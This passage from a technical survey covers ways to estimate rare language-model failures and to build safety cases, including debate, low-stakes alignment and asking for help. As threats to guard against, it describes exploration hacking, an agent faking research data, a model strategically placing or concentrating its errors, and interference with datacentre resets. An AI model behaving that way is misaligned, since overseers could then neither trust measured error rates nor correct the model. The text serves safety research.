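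The ranking of the methods depends on how researchers score them. Wu and Hilton's loss gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high. The penalty for an estimate of zero is infinite, so they adjusted the estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that an overseer would not have the true probabilities. They found that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens, while activation extrapolation tends to overestimate because the two parts of the vector are uncorrelated but not independent.

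The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, hopes to extend this approach to catastrophes that no search would find. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a detector that flags an action only if 20 internal features are all active. If each feature is active 1% of the time, the probability of a flag is 10⁻⁴⁰ when the features are independent, but 1% when they always occur together. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence.

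Its researchers also considered modelling each layer's activations by minimising a KL divergence. They note that the fit may ignore features that matter only in rare cases, because KL is an average. A "lethality" feature, for example, could be important for predicting catastrophes but almost useless for modelling ordinary inputs.

#### Splitting a rare event into steps

A probability of one in 10,000 is the product of four probabilities of one in ten. Multilevel methods estimate each factor separately. They test a set of cases, keep the 10% that come closest to failure, generate variations that are at least as close, and repeat.

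Parulekar and Liu applied this idea to activations instead of prompts. When overestimates and underestimates carried roughly equal penalties, their method beat activation extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. Activation extrapolation could do better when underestimates carried a much larger penalty, because its errors were mostly overestimates. An overseer who fears a missed catastrophe more than a false alarm might therefore prefer activation extrapolation.

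Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues applied the idea to models they could reach only by sending prompts (*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, 2026). They turned random vectors into 40-token prompts using a small open model's vocabulary, and measured the length of each response. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the successive thresholds were 492, 1,022, 2,243 and 6,000 tokens. From 3,700 tests, they estimated that the probability of a response of at least 6,000 tokens was 0.00023. The same number of ordinary random prompts would have a 42% chance of producing no such response.

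In four comparisons with direct sampling, the average estimate fell within the 95% confidence interval. However, the probabilities describe prompts generated by a small model, not those of real users. Using a different small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore recommend the method for comparing models on the same prompts, not for predicting failure rates in deployment. They also measured only excessive length and repetition, which are easier to score on a scale than most serious harms.

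*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) applies a similar idea within a response. The method samples only from the original model, so it doesn't require building an altered one. It periodically shifts more of the sampling towards partial responses that seem, based on the model's internal activations, more likely to end in the rare event. In the paper's experiments on safety-related tasks, this was more efficient and reliable than direct sampling.

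#### Forecasting the riskiest query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to predict how likely the riskiest query in a much larger deployment is to cause a failure. For each test query, they measure the probability p that it causes a failure, rather than only recording whether it did. They assume that −ln p for the riskiest query falls by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

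Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a failure probability p of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If −ln p keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest query will have a failure probability of 0.2% among 10,000 queries, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest failure probabilities in the test, using the scale −ln(−ln p).

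They tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 test queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the values on the same scale. With 900 test queries and 90,000 deployment queries, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

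In most of these experiments, p was the probability of one specific harmful answer or keyword, which takes a single run of the model to compute. Real failures can take many forms, so Jones and colleagues also sampled repeatedly from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted responses that contained a relevant keyword. In this test, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

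The forecast assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that the highest test values already show the shape of the tail. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that these conditions can fail in practice. On real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested. In one example, chosen for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a set of 2,050.

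A rare kind of prompt can cause a catastrophic failure. If it appears once in 10,000 queries, a test of 1,000 queries will probably miss it, while a deployment of a million will include about 100 such prompts. If a model's behaviour on common prompts reveals little about its behaviour on the rare kind, no forecast based only on common prompts can be accurate.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. They repeatedly divide a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and fine-tune the model to make the forecast more accurate. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. For one model on the toxic prompts, the median reduction was a factor of 3.3. The training relies on rare inputs in the large set, so an overseer has little reason to expect it to help with kinds of input missing from that set.

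### Certified lower bounds

Nazeri and colleagues calculate a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a language model responds harmfully to a given prompt, as judged by a given harm detector. The model's possible responses form a tree that branches at every token, and their algorithm explores the branches that look most likely to lead to harm. When a partial response is already harmful, all its continuations count as harmful too, so the algorithm adds the probability of that partial response to the lower bound.

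In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the algorithm proved that the probability of a harmful response was at least 0.00004%. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful responses and gave an upper limit of 5%. The true probability could therefore be anywhere between two bounds that differ by a factor of more than 100,000. The detector counted a response as harmful if it contained any word from a short list, so it would also have counted a refusal that used one of those words.

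The lower bound can prove that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. Proving an upper bound the same way would require adding up the probabilities of harmless responses until they totaled almost 1, and ordinary responses are far too varied for that.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control gives an upper bound on the average of the loss the overseer cares about, so it needs no transfer function. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) used it to check medical summaries written by a language model. A second model scores how well the source supports each sentence, and the system flags sentences that score at or below a threshold. The loss is 1 if any unsupported sentence in a summary goes unflagged, and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold can only add flags, so it never increases the loss.

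The developer labels n documents and chooses the lowest threshold for which

(total loss on the n documents + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ target.

With 350 documents and a target of 15%, at most 51 can contain an unflagged error. The average loss on a new document is then at most 15%, whatever the quality of the scores. If the developer also knew the new document's labels, they could choose the lowest threshold that kept the average loss over all 351 documents within the target. The new document is equally likely to be any of the 351, so its expected loss would also be within the target. The actual rule counts the new document's loss as 1, the worst possible value, so its threshold is never lower than this one and its loss is no higher.

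For omissions, Bedi and colleagues set two thresholds, one for the importance of a source sentence and one for whether the summary leaves it out. The loss is the share of a document's important omissions that the system fails to point out. They used a related method, Learn-Then-Test, which ensures with 95% confidence that the average loss is within the target. By the exact form of the 3/n rule, a target of 15% requires at least 19 labelled documents, because 0.85¹⁹ is just below 5%.

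| Source of the documents | Mean loss | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Documents with any missed omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient conversations | 5.7% | 50% | 100% | 11.9% |
| Hospital stays | 10.4% | 33% | 67% | 63.0% |
| Radiology reports | 2.0% | 0% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Full encounter notes | 9.1% | 21% | 30% | 93.6% |
| Research articles | 7.4% | 25% | 42% | 55.9% |

The mean loss met the 15% target on all five datasets, but the 99th-percentile loss was 100% on two of them. One of these, the radiology reports, had the lowest mean loss. Short documents often have only one important omission, so missing it means a loss of 100%. Long documents rarely have such a high loss, but the system missed at least one omission in most of them. A doctor who needs every omission flagged would learn little from the mean.

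The guarantee also depends on the labels, which came from GPT-5. When Bedi and colleagues used two doctors' labels for 15 of the conversations, the mean omission loss was 6.7% with one doctor's and 21.0% with the other's. Both guarantees also assume that new documents resemble the labelled ones, and thresholds chosen for one kind of document were less reliable on another.

An overseer can set the loss to 1 when a catastrophe happens and 0 otherwise. But even if none of the n labelled cases is a failure, the conformal rule requires 1/(n + 1) to be at or below the target. A target of one in a million therefore requires at least 999,999 labelled cases. This is about a third of the number the 3/n rule requires, because the conformal guarantee holds on average rather than with 95% confidence.

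## Chaining the bounds in an argument for safe deployment

An overseer has to apply several of the earlier bounds in a row to get from a preference loss to the quality of a trained policy. A safety argument then also has to turn an error rate into a limit on harm.

### From preference loss to policy regret

Suppose a reward model has an excess log loss of 0.0001 nats on people's preferences, and neither the true nor the estimated difference between two rewards exceeds 3. Suppose also that the coverage coefficient C is 16, the maximum for Best-of-16.

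The squared error of the preference probabilities is at most half the excess log loss. Converting the probabilities to rewards can multiply this error by up to 22.1², or about 490, where 22.1 is one over the smallest slope of the logistic function on the allowed range of reward differences. Ignoring constant factors, the policy regret is then at most √(C × squared reward error).

| Quantity | Bound | Value needed for a regret of 0.01 |
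|---|---|---|
| Excess log loss (nats) | 0.0001 | 0.000000026 |
| Squared probability error | 0.00005 | 0.000000013 |
| Squared reward error | 0.0245 | 0.0000063 |
| Policy regret | 0.63 | 0.01 |

A regret of 0.63 is about a fifth of the reward range. Lowering the regret bound to 0.01 requires an excess log loss about 3,900 times smaller. If the excess is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, that takes about 3,900 times as many comparisons.

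The direct bound on reward error is tighter because it avoids one factor of 22.1. It limits the squared reward error to 0.0044 and the regret to 0.27, and an excess log loss of 0.00000014 is then enough to keep the regret to 0.01 or less. Including the omitted constants makes both regret bounds somewhat looser. The full regret bound has one term for the comparison policy and one for the policy obtained, and the squared error on single responses is half that on differences. If both policies have a C of 16, the regret bound rises by a factor of √2, to 0.38 with the direct bound on reward error and 0.89 without it.

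Guaranteeing that catastrophes are rare requires far smaller losses. Suppose the comparison policy always earns the top reward and a catastrophe loses all 3 points. A regret of 0.01 still allows a catastrophe in one in 300 responses. To lower this to one in a million by the first route, the overseer would need an excess log loss of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ nats.

The overseer also has to know the excess loss, because using the raw loss instead can make the bound too loose to be useful. With 70% agreement on each pair, the raw loss is at least 0.61 nats, which would give a regret bound of 49 even though regret cannot exceed 3.

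### One root or two

This chain takes only one square root, because every step before the last keeps the error squared. If an earlier step also takes a root, the final bound depends on the fourth root of the loss. Making the bound ten times smaller then requires a loss 10,000 times smaller, rather than 100 times smaller.

Converting to total variation partway through a chain of bounds can weaken the final guarantee. Suppose the KL divergence between a teacher and its student is 0.0001 nats. The squared Hellinger distance is at most the KL divergence, so a regret bound that takes its square root gives about 0.01. An overseer who first applies Pinsker's inequality gets a total variation of at most 0.0071. The squared Hellinger distance is at most twice that, or 0.014, and its square root gives a regret bound of 0.12, about twelve times as high. Converting to total variation does no harm as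 the last step, because for rewards between 0 and 1 the regret is at most the total variation itself, 0.0071.

Classification error can cause the same problem. Suppose a developer trains a policy with a reward of 1 for each response that a harm filter allows and 0 for each one it blocks. Suppose also that every response is clearly harmful or clearly harmless, and that the filter's log loss is 0.0001 nats. The general square-root bound implies that the filter is wrong on at most 1.4% of the base policy's responses. Each mistake is a reward error of 1, so the squared reward error is at most 0.014, and the regret bound is 0.48 when C is 16.

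We can avoid the second square root here. Each wrong decision adds at least ln 2 to the total log loss, so the filter is wrong on at most 0.014% of responses, and the regret bound falls to 0.048. An overseer should therefore look for a linear bound in the middle of a chain before accepting a square-root bound there.

### The debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. The main worry is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data.

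The developer trains the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges part of the argument. The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could gain much by playing differently.
2. Near any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Further training during deployment keeps the error rate below ε, which is slightly higher than ε′.
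4. Errors at rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues do not think the argument is strong with current techniques. They wrote it to find out which pieces are missing.

#### Reaching an equilibrium

To support the first claim, a developer would have to show that debaters with realistic computing power can reach an equilibrium, that training has stopped improving them, and that it has not stopped at a point worse than the equilibrium. The last part is the hardest because a model may engage in exploration hacking, which means avoiding high-reward strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, a debater might consistently withhold a good counterargument to keep people from hearing it.

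One possible test is to hold the agent fixed and keep training its opponent. If the agent's reward barely falls, that is some evidence against exploration hacking. But Buhl and colleagues know of no reliable way to rule it out, and they call this a major gap.

#### From equilibrium to correct answers

The second claim needs a theorem that works like a transfer function. It would bound the share of wrong answers in terms of how much a debater could still gain, which takes the place of excess loss.

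Earlier forms of debate fail because of obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find. Suppose the debate is about whether a huge number is prime, and the number is really the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but a dishonest debater can still split the possible factors into ranges and claim that no range contains a factor. One of these claims is false, but the opponent would have to factor the number to find out which, and no known method does that in a reasonable time.

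*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate. A prover breaks the question into subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover picks a subclaim and earns reward if the estimator's probability is wrong and the prover knows in which direction. The debate continues on that subclaim until a person can judge what is left. If one of 100 subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each a 99% chance of being true, and the prover gains almost nothing by challenging any of them.

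The theorem requires arguments to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most a, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most s × a, for some constant s. In an example from the paper, two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. Overturning a quarter of the favourable studies would overturn the conclusion, so s is 4. If the prover can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects the answer, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. The July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the original main theorem, which had defined stability differently.

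Let d be the number of rounds after the opening one, and let g be the most that a debater could still gain. Under the theorem's conditions,

share of wrong answers ≤ 5 × s^(d+1) × g.

This bound has no square root, but its constant grows exponentially with the depth of the debate. With s = 4 and d = 5, the constant is 20,480. To guarantee an error rate of 1%, training would have to reduce g to 0.0000005, in a game whose payoffs range from −1 to 1. On all but a similarly tiny share of questions, the prover must also have a stable argument with subclaims it can answer. In the proof, the compute the estimator needs grows as 1/g², which is about four trillion here before other factors.

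Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a developer can tell from the prover's average payoff whether training has worked. In this example, an honest prover earns at least 1/4⁶, or about 0.00024, and against a good estimator the payoff is roughly proportional to the share of correct answers. To tell 99% correct from 100%, the developer would have to measure the average to within 0.0000024. If payoffs in single debates vary by about 1, that would take about 170 billion debates.

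Even a perfect equilibrium yields true answers only if an exhaustive debate, in which people judge every possible line of argument, would yield them too. Buhl and colleagues list several ways an exhaustive debate could fail to do so. Judges may share a bias. A debater may use the same word in two senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only one subclaim would miss this. Some knowledge comes from experience with many cases, and a debater may not be able to defend it step by step.

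#### Keeping the error rate and tolerating it

During deployment, the developer continues to use debate to evaluate every action the agent takes, and retrains the agent at regular intervals. This supports the third claim because the agent faces the same incentives as in training even when its tasks change.

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about every remaining error, since nobody knows where the errors will fall. They argue that sabotage would take at least Z bad actions during one run, and that an agent with error rate ε cannot take that many. A separate checking model also debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. Resetting the datacentre is meant to prevent errors from accumulating across runs.

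### Low-stakes alignment

The third and fourth claims depend on a condition that Buhl and colleagues take from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A setting is low-stakes if a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. The goal is then for the total shortfall, compared with an aligned system, to be at most of order

ρk√T,

where T is the number of decisions, ρ is the largest difference that any single decision can make to the total value, and k is the delay, in decisions, before retraining takes effect. The condition is that ρk, roughly the damage a system could do before retraining, is small compared with the total value at stake.

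This makes distribution shift much less of a problem. The system may handle new kinds of task badly at first, but the developer retrains it on them before the damage becomes serious. The average shortfall per decision falls as 1/√T, so mistakes made while adapting matter less the longer the system runs.

The bound assumes a perfect training objective. If the objective allows errors at rate ε′, Buhl and colleagues suggest a bound of order ρk√T + ρε′T. Suppose ρ, the most a single decision can lose, is one dollar, k is 10 and ε′ is 1%. Ignoring constants, each term is 10,000 dollars after a million decisions. After 100 million, the first term, for losses while the system adapts, is 100,000 dollars, and the second, for errors that training does not correct, is a million. The second term makes up a growing share of the total because it grows in proportion to T, while the first grows with √T.

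The usual proof of the √T rate covers gradient descent on convex losses. Christiano concedes that neural networks do not have convex losses, so the bound is hard to prove for them. He still expects a similar guarantee to hold in practice, because the experiments he knows of fit the theory. He also warns that low-stakes settings can be dangerous, because harm could build up through thousands of small changes that people do not understand.

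If one decision could destroy everything of value, ρ equals the total value at stake and the bound doesn't rule out any outcome. The third claim then fails too, because retraining after the first serious error comes too late.

### Errors that the model places

Learning theory usually treats errors as random. UK AISI's alignment team notes in its research agenda that the worst case for safety is a model that can "strategically control the failures". Such a model could have an error rate of ε and still behave well on almost every task, saving its errors for the ones that matter most.

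The debate safety case assumes the worst about each error, which covers errors on important tasks but does not by itself cover errors that cluster in the same run. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, so it averages one bad action per run, and it needs five in the same run to sabotage the research. If errors are independent, the chance of five or more in a run is 0.4%. But an agent that takes exactly five bad actions in every fifth run, and none in the others, has the same error rate and sabotages the research in 20% of runs.

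In general, the chance of at least Z bad actions in a run is at most the average number per run divided by Z. To keep the chance of sabotage below one in a million without assuming independence, the developer in this example would need an error rate below 0.0000005%. If errors were independent, a rate of 0.017% would be enough.

Resetting the datacentre may not prevent coordination between runs. Buhl and colleagues note that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they use the same underlying model. But they think it plausible that human judges are less likely to miss severe errors, and that the errors they do miss would therefore do little harm.

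### Asking for help

A system that asks for help in unfamiliar situations might avoid the errors that matter most. Standard guarantees for systems that learn while acting require only that the average shortfall per step go to zero. A learner that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps does well by this standard. But if each mistake has a 1% chance of causing irreversible harm, the chance of avoiding such harm altogether is about 0.004%.

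*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) sets a stricter goal. The agent can ask a mentor what to do, as an AI doctor might ask a supervising doctor. As the number of steps grows, both the total risk of catastrophe that the agent adds to the mentor's own and the share of steps on which it asks for help must go to zero.

They first prove that no algorithm can do this in general. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of situation, and knowing the right action in one doesn't help find the right action in another. An agent that asks 100 times in a million steps has to guess in at least 99% of these kinds of situation. If a wrong guess adds only 0.000025 to the risk on average, about half a million wrong guesses leave the agent roughly one chance in 250,000 of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor would have been certain to avoid it.

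The goal is achievable if we also assume that the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that standard methods can learn, and that an action the mentor recommends in one situation is almost as safe in similar ones. The agent then acts on what it has learned, but asks the mentor whenever the current situation is too far from those it has already asked about. The agent makes a limited number of mistakes because it learns, and the distance test limits the risk from each one.

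*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to earn reward. Its proof chains three conversions. The first turns a learner that gets feedback at every step into one that gets feedback only when it asks. The second adds the distance test. The third shows that the total shortfall in reward over T steps is at most T + 1 times the bound on total added risk, so a risk bound that stayed constant as T grew would give no useful limit on the shortfall.

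Ignoring constants and logarithms, the added risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks both scale as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. If n is 1 and T is a million, the agent makes about 32 mistakes that each add at most 0.001 to the risk, for a total of 0.03, and it asks on 3% of steps. If n is 10, both figures are 0.53. If n is 100, they are 0.93, so the agent asks on almost every step and the guarantee rules out very little.

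Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that data collected in advance could reduce it. They also note that the method needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and none exists. The guarantee doesn't fully answer the objection about chosen failures, because it covers only an algorithm that runs as designed. If the detector were part of the trained model, a model that chose its failures could treat a dangerous situation as familiar.

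### Abstaining and searching for bad contexts

A system could also decline to answer when it is unsure, but UK AISI points out that the hardest cases then drop out of the training data. Abstaining also lowers the error rate only if the system declines cases it would have got wrong. A model that chose which questions to fail on could instead decline only questions it would have got right. If it would get 1% of all questions wrong and declined 5% in this way, about 1.05% of the answers it gave would be wrong.

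Developers might instead look for the failures before deployment. *Eliciting bad contexts* (Irving, Bloom and Korbak, 2025) considers a model that behaves well in one context but in some sense knows of a related context in which it would behave badly. The task is to find a text that triggers the bad behaviour. Developers can easily confirm success by running the model on the text and reading the output.

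Such a search would help with several claims in the debate safety case. It could uncover counterarguments that a debater has been avoiding, which would reveal exploration hacking. It could also supply training examples that resemble the dangerous cases in deployment. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark for methods that edit a prompt to trigger a particular behaviour while keeping the text fluent.

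But Irving and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that no approach worked yet. They think methods that examine a model's internal workings are probably necessary. Constructing a complete bad context may also be harder for a model than detecting that one exists. Jailbreaks complicate the search further, since a determined attacker may get bad output from a model that has no tendency to misbehave on its own. The search should exclude such cases, but they are hard to define precisely. As with estimates of rare failures, a search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a bad context if one existed.

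UK AISI lists several of these problems as unsolved. Researchers do not know how to keep the error rate at ε during deployment, or how to restrict what a system can do in that ε fraction of cases. They have no version of debate that can abstain on unsafe questions while limiting the total loss to the user. They also lack bounds that connect an adversary's influence over a system to the severity of the resulting failure, which could range from a typo in a medical note to a hundredfold overdose.

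For high-stakes settings, UK AISI asks whether developers could apply something like online training to candidate actions before the system carries any of them out. Buhl and colleagues think this might restore the third claim, because it would keep the error rate among the candidates at ε. Generating many candidates before acting would reduce the shortfall further, but they expect this to restore the fourth claim only in part, because a single bad action that passed the evaluation could still be catastrophic. UK AISI also proposes averaging over many outputs, so that no single response determines what happens.
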